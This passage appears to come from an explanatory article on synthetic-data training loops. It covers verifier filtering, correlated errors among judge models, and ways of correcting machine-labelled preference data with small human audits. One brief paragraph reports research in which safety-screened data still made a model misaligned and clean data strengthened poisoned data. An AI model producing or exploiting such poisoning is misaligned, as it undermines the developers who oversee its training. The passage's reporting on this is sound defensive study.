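The effect can be strong when the preference is weak. Suppose the chatbot writes two drafts for each prompt, 40% of all drafts are warm, and the selector chooses the cool draft 73% of the time when one is warm and the other cool. (This is the same preference as the one-point penalty in the last section.) If $p$ is the share of warm drafts, the next model's share is

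$$p_{\text{next}} = p^2 + 2p(1-p) \times 0.27$$

because both drafts are warm with probability $p^2$, and a warm draft wins 27% of the mixed pairs. Over five rounds, the share falls from 40% to 29%, 19%, 12%, 7% and 4%. Each round follows the selector's preferences exactly, with no further optimisation, yet warm replies almost disappear.

If the company's staff make the selections without that bias, the share of warm replies stays the same on average. If they prefer warmth in the right places, the loop will strengthen that pattern too. So human selection helps to the extent that people's choices reflect the target concept.

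Most companies' models learn from more than their own output. *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, a 2026 paper from the ICML machine-learning conference, studies several models that train on one another's output. In the researchers' analysis, human selection always improves the alignment of an isolated model, but interactions with other models can weaken or even reverse that improvement in the long run. They support this with experiments on simplified models, image generators and language models.

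A reversal could happen if a second company trained its chatbot to avoid replies like the first chatbot's. As the first company's staff selected warmer replies, the second chatbot would become colder, and its replies would enter the first company's training data. The first chatbot could then become colder even if the staff chose well in every round.

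## Can checking or filtering the synthetic data stop the error?

Staff can't read every reply that a loop produces, so developers usually leave most of the selection to a verifier. A confidence threshold is already a simple filter, but it relies on the labeler's own scores. A verifier adds a second judgment, which can come from a test program, another model or a person. The procedure has four steps:

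1. A model generates labels or answers, often several for each question.
2. The verifier accepts or rejects each one.
3. The developer discards the rejected ones and trains the student on the rest.
4. In a repeated loop, the student generates the next batch.

The verifier only has to recognise a correct answer, which is often easier than producing one. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024) measured the difference in *Beyond Model Collapse*. They trained a small network on 200,000 examples to find the eigenvalues of a 5×5 matrix, which are five numbers calculated from its 25 entries. They counted an answer as right if its total error was below 1%.

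The network's first answer was right for 20.2% of matrices. When it produced 50 candidates for each matrix, at least one was right 60.4% of the time. But the candidate to which it assigned the highest probability was right only 19.2% of the time, so its probabilities failed to identify many of the correct answers it produced. An outside check can find some of them with little computation. For example, a matrix's eigenvalues must add up to the sum of its diagonal entries, so comparing the two sums rules out many wrong answers.

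### How good the verifier must be

Let $p$ be the labeler's error rate, $\phi$ the chance that the verifier keeps a correct label, and $\psi$ the chance that it keeps a wrong one. Of all the original labels, a share $(1-p)\phi$ are correct and survive, while a share $p\psi$ are wrong and survive. The correct ones are in the majority if

$$p < p_* = \frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}$$

Feng and colleagues proved that this majority determines the outcome for a linear classifier with two equally common classes and unlimited data. Below $p_*$, the student agrees with the best possible classifier on every example, and above it, the student disagrees on every example.

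With no verifier, $p_*$ is 0.5. A verifier that keeps every correct label and half of the wrong ones raises it to 0.67, and a perfect verifier raises it to 1. Only the ratio of $\psi$ to $\phi$ matters, so a verifier that discards 90% of correct labels can still work if it discards 99% of wrong ones.

The results are less extreme when data are limited. In Feng and colleagues' simulations, training on examples selected by a perfect verifier gave the same accuracy as training on true labels. With the weakest of three verifiers, a student trained on about 10,000 selected examples did better than one trained on more, presumably because larger samples let a student learn the verifier's mistakes more precisely.

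To test the theory on eigenvalue prediction, the researchers had the network (the generator) answer up to 10 million new matrices, then trained fresh networks (the students) on its answers. Without a verifier, a student trained on 10 million answers, 50 times the original data, was still worse than the generator. With a perfect verifier, accuracy nearly doubled. The researchers also tried verifiers that kept every correct answer and a random share of the wrong ones. The student overtook the generator at a $p_*$ of about 0.65, which means a verifier could let through roughly half of the wrong answers before the benefit disappeared. The theorem predicted the pattern better than the exact value, since it would have put that point at the generator's error rate, about 80%.

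A further test used a looser tolerance of 2%, at which the generator was right 66.9% of the time, and 1 million generated examples.

| Training data | Fresh network | Generator trained further |
|---|---|---|
| First answers, unchecked | 60.5% | 61.6% |
| Only answers that passed the check | 72.1% | 61.8% |
| Best of 50 candidates | 84.0% | 74.1% |

Simply discarding wrong answers helped a fresh network but left the generator worse than before. The data could also make a better model worse. A network that started at 93% fell to 87.3% after training on the best of 50 candidates.

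The summarisation experiment had no clear line between right and wrong. Feng and colleagues trained Llama 2, a language model from Meta, on an eighth of a collection of 307,000 news articles with professional summaries. They then had it summarise all the articles and compared three ways of selecting from the results:

- **Human summaries.** The researchers kept the summaries that shared the most words with the professional ones. A student trained on the top eighth beat a model trained on every professional summary.
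- **The generator's own probabilities.** This produced a student better than the generator, probably because it favoured articles that were easy to learn from.
- **A stronger model.** Llama 3 wrote better summaries than the generator, but selecting by its probabilities worked no better than selecting at random.

A model that is better at a task isn't necessarily a better judge of another model's attempts. A version of $p_*$ adapted to summaries predicted this ranking before training, but calculating that version required the professional summaries.

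### Where a biased verifier leads

The theorem of Feng and colleagues treats wrong labels as independent noise, a limitation that Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, point out. Their own analysis allows the verifier to be wrong in a consistent direction. The model has to learn a list of weights $\theta^*$ that turns an example's features $x$ into a number $y$, apart from some random noise. The verifier has its own version of the weights, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated answer if

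$$|y - x^\top\theta_c| \le r\|x\| + \sigma_c$$

The model starts from a small set of real data, generates new answers, and retrains only on those the verifier accepts. The verifier accepts an answer only if it is close to what the verifier's weights, $\theta_c$, predict. The number $r$ sets how much disagreement the verifier tolerates, and $\sigma_c$ allows for noise. The verifier's bias is the distance between $\theta_c$ and the true weights, $\theta^*$.

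After one round, the model's error has three parts. The first comes from the randomness of the generated answers and shrinks as their number grows. The second is what remains of the original model's random error, which filtering reduces by removing answers far from the verifier's prediction. The third is the bias the verifier introduces.

Suppose first that the verifier has no bias. For one direction in the data, the squared error (in units of the noise variance) changes as follows:

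$$\frac{1}{\mu^2} \;\longrightarrow\; \frac{m^2}{\mu^2} + \frac{m}{n_1}$$

Here $\mu^2$ measures how much real data the original model had, $n_1$ is the number of accepted answers, and $m$ is a number below 1 that shrinks as the filter removes more of the random error. With $\mu^2 = 100$ and $m = 0.8$, one round changes the error from 0.01 to $0.0064 + 0.8/n_1$. This reduces the error if the verifier accepts more than 222 answers, but the error stays above 0.0064 however many it accepts.

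A biased verifier adds error that no amount of data removes, so it can help a poor model but harm a good one. If it adds 0.002, the round can still reduce the error from 0.01 to 0.0084. But a model with ten times as much real data starts at 0.001, and the same round would raise its error to about 0.0026.

Yi and colleagues proved that the model converges to the verifier's weights, $\theta_c$, over more rounds if the number of accepted answers keeps growing. Apart from noise, each round multiplies the model's distance from those weights by a factor below 1. In an example with a single weight, the true value is 0, the verifier's value is 1, the model starts at −2, and each round closes a fifth of the remaining distance to the verifier's value.

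| Round | Distance from the verifier's value | Model's error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 2.00 |
| 2 | 1.92 | 0.92 |
| 5 | 0.98 | 0.02 |
| 10 | 0.32 | 0.68 |
| Limit | 0 | 1.00 |

The model comes close to the truth before drifting towards the verifier's mistake, but only someone who knew the truth could tell when to stop. In the long run, the model's error equals the verifier's bias, whatever the starting point. A model that started at 0.5 would end up with twice its initial error. A stricter verifier, with a smaller $r$, only makes the model reach the verifier's bias faster.

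Experiments with an image generator showed the early gains and the plateau. The generator started from 500 pictures of handwritten digits, and a verifier trained on 60,000 real pictures kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's output for each digit. After 40 rounds, the generator scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real pictures, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000. Without the verifier, quality fell severely. Verifiers trained on fewer real pictures stopped helping early or made the generator worse. The improvement therefore depended on the verifier having seen real data that the generator had not.

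The theory assumes that one correct set of weights exists, which may not be true of language. Still, it suggests that filtering can stop the chatbot company's labels from drifting at random, but that if the verifier's concept is "manipulative or warm", repeated filtering will pull the student towards that concept.

### When a stricter check makes things worse

Even a perfect verifier can be too strict. *Statistical Analysis of Synthetic Data with Verification* (Sheen and Zhou, 2026) studies a verifier that accepts an answer only if it is within a distance $\delta$ of the truth. The model adds random variation of size $\tilde\sigma$ to its answers, much as a language model can give different replies to the same question.

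This random variation is useful because the accepted answers are the ones in which it happened to cancel the model's mistake. When the model retrains all its weights on enough accepted answers, the error left over from the original model shrinks roughly in proportion to $(\delta/\tilde\sigma)^4$, so halving the tolerance cuts it to about a sixteenth. If the answers hardly vary, the verifier can only choose among questions, and it keeps those the model already answers well. Too much variation also hurts, because few answers pass and the accepted ones contain more noise.

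When the model retrained only some of its weights, tightening the check first reduced the error and then increased it. The frozen weights kept their mistakes, and fewer accepted examples made the remaining weights harder to estimate. Sheen and Zhou saw the same pattern in real data, where a model predicted human ratings, from 0 to 5, of how similar two sentences were. They tried 11 tolerances from about 0.04 to 3.8, and an intermediate one worked best whether the model retrained all its weights or half of them. Noise in the human ratings may have contributed to this pattern.

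With this perfect verifier, if the tolerance is small enough compared with the variation, each round shrinks the original error by at least a fixed factor until only sampling noise is left.

Selection that favours easy questions could also widen gaps between skills. In *Learning from Synthetic Data without Model Collapse in Iterative Instruction Tuning*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) use a strong external model to check answers. On school mathematics, training a Llama 3 model on accumulated synthetic data improved its already strong skills, such as problems about money, but weakened its algebra and scheduling.

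### A verifier that shares the misunderstanding

Suppose the chatbot company trains a verifier on the same 500 replies as its labeler, and the verifier also confuses warmth with manipulation. On warm, honest replies, it accepts 90% of the wrong "manipulative" labels and only 20% of the correct "fine" ones. On all other replies, it accepts 95% of correct labels and 10% of wrong ones.

| Kind of reply | Correct labels kept | Wrong labels kept | Wrong before | Wrong after | $p_*$ |
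|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm but honest | 200 of 1,000 | 2,700 of 3,000 | 75% | 93% | 0.18 |
| All others | 86,450 of 91,000 | 500 of 5,000 | about 5% | 0.6% | 0.90 |
| Total | 86,650 of 92,000 | 3,200 of 8,000 | 8% | 3.6% | 0.70 |

Overall, the filter removes more than half of the errors, and the 8% error rate is far below the breakdown point of 0.70. But within the warm, honest group, the error rate of 75% is far above the breakdown point of 0.18. For correct labels to be the majority there, a verifier would have to keep them more than three times as often as wrong ones, and this verifier keeps wrong labels more often than correct ones.

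*Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that a filtering loop removes the errors its verifier can detect and keeps the rest, which it can't distinguish from correct answers. Here the verifier also removes correct labels that contradict its mistake. It would delete condolences if the company used it to filter the chatbot's draft replies instead of the labels.

### Checking facts and checking values

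Programs can check some kinds of answer without learning a concept from examples. A compiler rejects code that breaks the rules of the language, and a test checks whether the code gives the required output. *Terminal-Universe* (2026) tested such filtering on examples of an AI carrying out computer tasks. On harder tasks, the student scored 55.4 when trained only on the examples that passed and 53.2 when trained on all of them, which was twice as much data. On another set, filtering barely changed the score (56.4 against 56.0). Even the larger gain is uncertain, because each score has a spread of 2 to 3 points, but the student did at least as well with less data.

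Program checks also contain errors. *Veritas* (2026) studied checks for Terminal-Bench, a test of work at a computer's command line. It found that checks written by AI agents erred mainly by rejecting correct solutions, while the official checks more often accepted wrong ones. *VerifierBench* (2026) examined cases in which agent-written checks required things the task did not. The agents had tested these checks, but either used only solutions that met the extra requirements or did not confirm that any valid solution would pass.

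If a program check rejects a valid solution, running that solution can show that the check is faulty. For a value concept, though, people first have to agree that the rejected example is valid. If the chatbot's verifier rejects a condolence labelled "fine", no program can show whether the label or the verifier is wrong.

A verifier for manipulation is another labeler. It has to learn the concept from a small seed or a written rule, so it runs the same risk of missing cases or learning shortcuts. The digit verifier succeeded because it had 120 times as many real pictures as the generator. A second model trained on the company's 500 labels lacks that advantage, unless its earlier training made it better at recognizing manipulation.

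Judging examples one at a time can also miss problems, because what a student model learns depends on the whole training set. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) found that data which had passed safety screening could still make a small research model misaligned. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) found that adding clean data can strengthen the effect of poisoned data in small models.

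### Several verifiers at once

Developers often combine several verifiers by majority vote. If three verifiers are each wrong on 10% of examples and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. If all three make the same mistakes, the majority is still wrong on 10%.

Language models that judge answers are somewhere in between. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average correlation of 0.21 between the errors of ten judges, which together carried about as much information as 3.5 independent ones. The earlier formula for raters who share working conditions gives the same result:

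$$\frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5$$

Adding more judges with the same correlation of 0.21 could never provide more information than $1/0.21$, or about 4.8, independent judges. The correlation was even higher among the most accurate models, including models from different companies. In up to 28% of comparisons between two systems, one appeared significantly better only because the analysis ignored these shared errors.

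Using several copies of one model as judges adds almost nothing over using a single copy. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), the errors of juries of copies of one Qwen3 model had correlations of 0.94 to 0.97, so even an unlimited number of copies would be equivalent to fewer than 1.1 independent judges. For MiniMax models the correlations were 0.66 to 0.71. Mixing model families didn't make the errors independent when all the judges received the same prompt. A panel can also do worse than its best member, as happened in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), where established ways of combining the votes didn't close the gap that the shared errors had created.

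A different type of judge may not help either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, which are built specifically for such judgments, and found that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors. Possible causes include an overly literal reading of the scoring guide and unwritten conventions that the human raters followed. Unwritten conventions would be especially troublesome for value concepts. If the company's rule against using emotion to influence users doesn't mention consolation, every judge that follows it may reject the same condolences.

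Giving the verifiers different information is more promising than giving them different architectures. *Co-training* uses two models that each see a different part of the same example and supply labels for each other. For the chatbot, one model might read the full reply, while the other reads only a list of its factual claims and requests, with the tone removed. Suppose the first model is wrong on 75% of the 4,000 warm, honest replies and the second is wrong on 5%, independently. They would disagree on 2,900 of these replies and share a mistake on 150. If the second model had learned the same error as the first, they could agree on all 3,000 wrong labels.

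Independent views also make it safer for the models to train each other. The list used by the second model doesn't record warmth, so the first model's wrong labels may act like random errors, which training can average out. But this fails if something else in the list correlates with warmth. If most condolences mention a death, the second model could learn that replies about death are manipulative. It would also miss manipulation that works entirely through tone, so neither model should automatically overrule the other.

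Disagreements between judges are therefore most useful for picking out replies for people to read. Agreement is much weaker evidence because judges can make the same mistakes, and Hossain and colleagues recommend using a small set of trusted examples to reveal them.

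## How should a limited budget of human labels be spent?

Suppose the chatbot company can afford to have its staff label another 2,000 replies. The simplest plan is to pick them at random from the 100,000, replace their machine labels with the staff's, and train the student on the mixture. This would correct about 160 wrong labels and leave about 7,840. The staff would read about 80 of the warm, honest replies and correct about 60, so the share of warm, honest replies with wrong labels would fall from 75% to 73.5%. A student that learns the majority label would still mark all such replies as manipulative.

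*RLTHF* (Xu, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2025) reports the same problem with preference labels. The researchers trained a reward model on GPT-4o's labels for pairs of answers. In each of five rounds, they added human labels for another 4% of the pairs, choosing pairs that GPT-4o had probably got wrong. The reward model's accuracy rose from 75.0% to 75.8%, practically the same as the 75.7% it reached without any human labels. When they also repeated each human label four times in the training data and left out many doubtful machine labels, accuracy reached 87.7%.

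### Measuring the error and subtracting it

The company could instead use the 2,000 replies as an audit set, to estimate how far the machine labels are off across the whole dataset. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, give the method. Let $f$ be the machine label and $Y$ the human one, each 1 for "manipulative" and 0 for "fine". With $N$ machine-labelled replies and $n$ audited ones, the corrected share of manipulative replies is

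$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(\tilde x_i) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big(f(x_i)-Y_i\big)$$

The first term is the machine estimate. The second is the average difference between machine and human labels on the audit set. On average, this difference equals the labeler's overcount, so subtracting it gives the right share however inaccurate the labeler is. If half of the company's replies are manipulative, the labeler marks 53% that way. An audit that measured this 3-point overcount exactly would correct the figure to 50%.

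A real audit measures the bias with some error, which depends on how much the differences vary. Among the 100,000 replies, $f-Y$ is $+1$ for the 5,500 fine replies marked as manipulative, $-1$ for the 2,500 manipulative ones marked as fine, and 0 for the rest. This gives

$$\text{mean} = \frac{5{,}500-2{,}500}{100{,}000} = 0.03 \qquad \text{variance} = 0.08-0.03^2 \approx 0.079$$

The standard deviation is about 0.28, so the standard error of the measured bias is $0.28/\sqrt n$.

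| Audited replies | Standard error (points) | 95% interval around a measured 3 points | Chance of detecting the bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 2.0 | −0.9 to 6.9 | about 1 in 3 |
| 700 | 1.1 | 0.9 to 5.1 | about 4 in 5 |
| 2,000 | 0.6 | 1.8 to 4.2 | over 99% |

An audit of 200 replies can't reliably distinguish this labeler from an unbiased one. Ignoring the machine labels would still be worse, because the standard error from human labels alone would be 3.5 points with 200 replies and 1.1 with 2,000. Adding the machine labels improves precision about as much as tripling the number of human labels would.

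That advantage depends on the machine labeler being fairly accurate. If half the replies are manipulative and the labeler makes false positives and false negatives equally often, the variance of $f-Y$ equals its error rate, while the variance of $Y$ is 0.25. The plain correction is therefore less precise than human labels alone when the error rate exceeds 25%. *PPI++* (2023) avoids this by giving poor machine labels less weight.

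The audit labels must also be independent of the labeler. The company can't reuse its 500 seed labels, because the labeler was trained on them and would look more accurate than it is. If the company can't afford new labels, it could train a labeler on half of the seed labels and audit it with the other half. Zrnic and Candès (2023), in *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference*, got consistently more precise results by training on most of the labels, measuring the errors on the rest, and rotating until every label had been used for both.

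### Auditing warm replies more heavily

You can't tell from a measured bias of 3 points which replies cause it. Suppose someone at the company suspects the warm ones. A simple classifier can pick out warm replies without knowing which are manipulative. Say it finds 10,000, of which 4,000 are honest and 6,000 manipulative, and that the labeler wrongly marks 3,000 of the honest replies as manipulative and 300 of the manipulative ones as honest. The labeler then overcounts manipulation among warm replies by $(3{,}000-300)/10{,}000$, or 27 points.

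| Audit | Warm replies read | Standard error for all replies (true bias 3 points) | Standard error for warm replies (true bias 27 points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 at random | about 20 | 2.0 | 11 |
| 200, half of them warm | 100 | 2.1 | 5 |
| 2,000 at random | about 200 | 0.6 | 3.6 |

In the middle row, each audited warm reply represents 100 replies and each of the others represents 900, so the overall estimate has to weight them accordingly. That estimate is no more precise than before, because most of its uncertainty comes from random slips among the other 90,000 replies. But the misunderstanding is now easy to see. Warm replies are a tenth of the data, so they add 2.7 points to the overall bias, with a standard error of 0.5. Reading 100 warm replies measures this part of the bias about as precisely as a random audit of 2,000 replies measures the whole.

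This works only if someone thinks of warmth beforehand. A random audit is better for finding a problem nobody suspected. In an audit of 2,000 replies, staff and the labeler would disagree on about 160, and about 60 of those would be condolences, deserved praise and similar replies. The company could start with a random audit, read the disagreements, and spend the remaining labels on any pattern it finds.

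Zrnic and Candès (2024), in *Active Statistical Inference*, generalise the weighting. Each reply enters the audit with its own probability $\pi(x)$, and the estimate divides each measured difference by that probability:

$$\hat\theta = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left(f(x_i) + \big(Y_i-f(x_i)\big)\frac{\xi_i}{\pi(x_i)}\right)$$

Here $\xi_i$ is 1 for audited replies and 0 for the others. A reply with a 1% chance of selection counts a hundredfold when selected, so the estimate stays right on average whatever the probabilities. They do affect its variance:

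$$\frac1N\left(\mathrm{Var}(Y) + \mathbb E\left[(Y-f)^2\Big(\frac{1}{\pi(x)}-1\Big)\right]\right)$$

For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when $\pi(x)$ is proportional to the typical size of the labeler's error on replies like $x$. Nobody knows this size in advance, so for yes-or-no labels Zrnic and Candès substitute the labeler's uncertainty, $2\min(p,1-p)$, where $p$ is its probability for "manipulative". In experiments on opinion surveys, census data and proteins, active selection could reduce the number of human labels needed by over 80% compared with using human labels alone. This reduction applies to estimating a statistic, such as a share or an average, not to training a student.

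Like a confidence threshold, this rule handles confident mistakes badly. Suppose the labeler is unsure about 20,000 replies (uncertainty 0.8), which contain 4,000 of its 5,000 random slips. It is confident about the other 80,000 (uncertainty 0.1), which contain the other 1,000 slips and all 3,000 mistakes about warmth. If the labeler made only random slips, selecting by uncertainty would give a variance about a quarter lower than a random audit would. With the mistakes about warmth included, the variance is about a third higher than in a random audit, because the audit rarely selects one of these mistakes and each one it selects counts for 120 replies. *Robust Sampling for Active Statistical Inference* (2025) offers a selection rule designed to do no worse than either random or uncertainty-based selection.

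### Correcting the training loss

Subtracting 3 points corrects a count but doesn't train a better model. Xia, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Alignment with Biased AI Feedback*, apply the same subtraction to the loss that preference training minimises. For a pair of answers $y_1$ and $y_2$, let

$$h = \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_1)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1)} - \log\frac{\pi(y_2)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_2)}\right)$$

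This measures how much more the policy favours $y_1$ than the reference model does. The DPO loss $\ell(z)$ is $-\log\sigma(h)$ if the label $z$ is 1 (meaning $y_1$ is better) and $-\log\sigma(-h)$ if it is 0, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function. With machine labels $\hat z$ and human labels $z$, the Debiased DPO loss is

$$L = \frac1N\sum_{\text{machine-labelled}}\ell(\hat z_i) \;-\; \frac1n\sum_{\text{audited}} w_i\,\big(\ell(\hat z_i)-\ell(z_i)\big)$$

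The first sum is ordinary DPO on the machine labels. The second estimates how much errors in those labels distort the first. The weight $w_i$ corrects for audited answers that come from a different source than the machine-labelled ones, such as an older chatbot. It is the probability that the source of the machine-labelled pairs would produce pair $i$, divided by the probability that the source of the audited pairs would. If the audited pairs are a random sample of the machine-labelled ones, every weight is 1.

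In Pham, Nguyen and colleagues' *DeDPO* (2026), which uses almost the same loss for image generators, an algebraic rearrangement explains why this does more than mixing. The loss amounts to ordinary training in which unaudited examples keep their machine labels and each audited example gets the target

$$\text{machine label} + \frac{\text{all examples}}{\text{audited examples}}\times(\text{human label}-\text{machine label})$$

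If the two labels agree, nothing changes. If they differ, the correction is multiplied, by 50 in the company's case (100,000 divided by 2,000).

The same formula works for a classifier. The staff find about 60 wrong labels among the warm, honest replies, and each correction counts as 50, for a total of about 3,000, which matches the number of wrong labels in the group. The average target for these replies drops from 0.75 to 0, so even a student that can't tell them apart learns to mark them as fine. Plain mixing would leave the average at 0.735. With only 200 audited replies, the correction is still right on average but less dependable. The staff would typically find between four and eight of these mistakes, each counted 500 times, so the correction could remove 2,000 to 4,000 errors instead of the actual 3,000.

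### How well the corrected loss works

For their main tests, Xia and colleagues took preference datasets, flipped 40% of the labels at random to imitate a poor labeler, and restored the true labels for a random 20% of the pairs. They compared ordinary DPO on the mixture, Debiased DPO, and DPO with all the true labels. In a further test, a small Qwen model supplied the machine labels and a larger one supplied labels in place of people. The table shows win rates against the starting model for the sentiment task and against reference answers for the other tasks.

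| Task | Source of wrong labels | Uncorrected | Corrected | All true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive film reviews (sentiment) | 40% random flips | 83.9% | 93.3% | 96.1% |
| Summaries | 40% random flips | 65.0% | 78.8% | 80.4% |
| Dialogue | 40% random flips | 55.3% | 67.1% | 68.0% |
| Dialogue | Weak AI annotator | 72.3% | 79.1% | 83.7% |

The correction closed 77 to 92% of the gap in the tests with random flips, but only 60% with the weak annotator, whose labels matched the larger model's on 62% of pairs. The weak-annotator test, in the last row, is closer to the chatbot's situation because a real labeler's errors aren't scattered at random.

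Some of the "human" labels in these tests came from language models. GPT-4o mini supplied them for the sentiment task. In the last row, the larger Qwen model both supplied the labels and judged the results, so the test measured how well the policy learned that model's preferences. The summary tests and the first dialogue test used human labels, and GPT-4o mini judged the results.

The method also needs overlap between the audited and machine-labelled answers. Xia and colleagues prove that the policy's expected reward falls short of the best possible by at most an amount of the order of

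$$\frac{1}{\beta\epsilon}\left(\sqrt{\frac vN}+\sqrt{\frac{v\nu}{n}}+\sqrt\nu\,\|\hat w-w\|\right)$$

where $v$ measures how flexible the policy is, $\nu$ is the rate at which machine and human labels disagree, and $\hat w$ is the estimate of the weights. Halving the disagreement halves the number of human labels needed to keep the middle term the same. The number $\epsilon$ reflects the overlap and makes the limit useless as it approaches zero. If the audited replies come from an older chatbot that never offered condolences, no weighting can reveal how the labeler treats condolences. For the same reason, an audit goes out of date when a policy starts writing new kinds of reply or a student takes over the labelling.

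Xia and colleagues also propose Debiased Identity Preference Optimization (DIPO), which directly estimates how often people would prefer the policy's answers to the reference model's, without assuming that a hidden score lies behind each preference. Its main theoretical advantage is that its error depends largely on the product of the errors in the weights and in the AI's judgments, so it works well if either is accurate. In practice it recovered less, raising the win rate on the sentiment task from 79.9% to 87.4%, compared with 96.4% for true labels. On summaries it did slightly worse than a simpler uncorrected method. However, it was trained for only one pass through the data to save computing time.

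The image experiments give better evidence about realistic errors, because the machine labels came from a vision-language model that agreed with people on about 80% of pairs. Pham and colleagues scored the generated images with PickScore, an automatic measure trained on human preferences.

| Training labels | Stable Diffusion 1.5 | SDXL |
|---|---|---|
| 1,250 human | 21.76 | 22.57 |
| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, uncorrected | 21.71 | 22.61 |
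| 1,250 human and 3,750 machine, corrected | 21.91 | 22.83 |
| 5,000 human | 21.88 | 22.84 |

Adding 3,750 machine labels without the correction made Stable Diffusion 1.5 slightly worse than training it on the human labels alone. With the correction, a quarter of the human labels worked as well as all of them. Increasing the number of machine labels from 3,800 to 98,800 barely changed the score, which went from 21.71 to 21.69 without the correction and from 21.91 to 21.89 with it. On a second dataset, the correction made hardly any difference.

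Pham and colleagues also replaced the model's labels with true labels and flipped 20% of them at random to keep the error rate about the same. Both methods did worse than with the model's own labels (21.49 uncorrected and 21.72 corrected), so systematic errors aren't always more harmful than random ones. Perhaps the model was mostly wrong about pairs of similar quality, where a mistake does little harm.

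The correction does little when the labeler has learned from the audit labels, because machine and human labels then agree on the audited pairs and there is almost no difference to subtract. When an image generator supplied its own machine labels during training, the gain was only 0.02 to 0.05 points. Pham and colleagues therefore prefer a labeler that never saw the human labels.

### Which examples should people label?

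A company can also use its human labels to replace machine labels that are probably wrong. The usual choice is to replace the labels the machine was least certain about, but Lu and Smith (2025), in *Feeding LLM Annotations to BERT Classifiers at Your Own Risk*, found that this hardly helped. They had a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters label texts for a much smaller student, then replaced some of those labels with true ones. They chose either the most uncertain labels or those that changed when the prompt contained different worked examples. The table gives the student's accuracy.

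| Training labels | Product categories | Political stance | Hate speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine labels only | 92.7% | 71.5% | 83.9% |
| Most uncertain replaced | 91.8% | 71.1% | 81.6% |
| Changeable ones replaced | 95.1% | 81.6% | 89.2% |
| All true labels | 96.3% | 83.6% | 91.1% |

The two strategies may have replaced different numbers of labels, so they may not have cost the same. Still, if a label changes when the examples in the prompt change, the labeler isn't applying a consistent rule, and a high probability under a single prompt can hide this. The chatbot company could show its labeler different parts of the seed and send staff the replies whose labels change. This would catch the confusion about warmth if some parts of the seed contained honest, warm replies and others didn't. If warmth went with manipulation throughout the seed, the labeler would give the same wrong labels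 every time.

The full method of Xu and colleagues uses a reward model to find probable mistakes:

1. A language model labels every pair, and a reward model trains on the labels.
2. The researchers sort the pairs by how strongly the reward model's scores support the label.
3. They reverse the labels that the scores contradict most strongly, without asking anyone, and have people label the pairs that come next.
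4. A new reward model trains on the human labels, repeated several times, and the best-supported machine labels. The cycle then starts again.

On Anthropic's public comparisons of chatbot answers, this raised accuracy from GPT-4o's 74.7% to 89.6% with human labels for 6% of the data. On summaries, accuracy rose from 78.8% to 88.0% with human labels for 7%. The gain per human label was 15.9 times that of randomly placed labels on the chatbot data and 5.3 times on the summaries. Xu and colleagues also trained policies on the different labels and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to judge them against the starting model.

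| Labels used to train the policy | Win rate, chatbot answers | Win rate, summaries |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o only | 49.2% | 59.2% |
| GPT-4o and 6–7% random human labels | 52.5% | 59.8% |
| GPT-4o and 6–7% targeted human labels | 58.1% | 62.3% |
| All human | 55.7% | 60.2% |

The savings may be smaller with ordinary raters. The 88% match on summaries is well above the agreement between people that Lee and colleagues reported, so the reference labels were probably unusually consistent.

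This kind of routing could go wrong for the chatbot. A model trained on the machine labels would learn that warmth is manipulative, so it would strongly support the 3,000 wrong labels on warm, honest replies and contradict the 1,000 correct ones. Some of the correct labels would go to the staff, who would confirm them, and repeating their answers would start to teach the right rule. But step 3 might reverse the other correct labels. To guard against a basic misunderstanding, Xu and colleagues have people check a small sample of the best-supported labels, under 0.1% of the data. For the company, that would be fewer than 100 replies, with only a handful of warm, honest ones.

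Targeted labels also can't be used to estimate the overall error rate unless every example had a known chance of selection. It therefore makes sense to keep part of the budget for a random audit, even when most labels go to probable mistakes.

### Labels or comparisons

Judging which of two proposed labels is closer to the truth may take a person much less time than working out the right label. Dong, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Labels or Preferences?*, work out how to divide a budget between the two. Two AI models label everything at no cost, a human comparison of their labels costs 1, and a full human label costs $\rho$. Let $e_3$ be the information in the free data, $e_2$ the information once a comparison is added, and $e_1$ the information with a full label. If the company doesn't choose which particular examples get which kind of judgment, the best plan includes some comparisons whenever

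$$\rho > \frac{e_1-e_3}{e_2-e_3}$$

If a comparison adds a quarter as much information as a full label, some comparisons are worth buying once a full label costs more than four times as much as a comparison.

Comparisons can't replace labels altogether. Dong and colleagues proved that the estimate's variance grows without limit as the share of full labels goes to zero, provided that full labels contain some information that comparisons don't. Comparisons miss the mistakes that both models make. If the only possible labels are "manipulative" and "fine" and the models disagree about a reply, one of them must be right, so a comparison reveals the true label. But if both wrongly mark a condolence as manipulative, a person who can only choose between them can't correct the mistake.

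Dong and colleagues tested their method by estimating how politeness relates to hedging phrases such as "I think" in 5,512 online requests that people had rated for politeness. GPT-4o mini and a DeepSeek model supplied the free ratings. For the same budget, the method gave narrower confidence intervals than spending everything on full labels, and the intervals still contained the true value about as often as they should. But the researchers calculated the comparisons from the human ratings instead of asking people to make them, so the test leaves out any mistakes people would make. They also assumed that a full label cost 20 to 200 times as much as a comparison. Marking a chatbot reply "manipulative" or "fine" takes little longer than choosing between two labels, so the company would probably gain less.

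A company auditing several concepts, such as "manipulative", "harmful" and "sycophantic", has to decide how many labels to give each concept and which examples to label. *Empirical Bayes Rebiasing* (2026), which pools information across related estimates, leaves this joint allocation to future work.

### When the human labels are wrong

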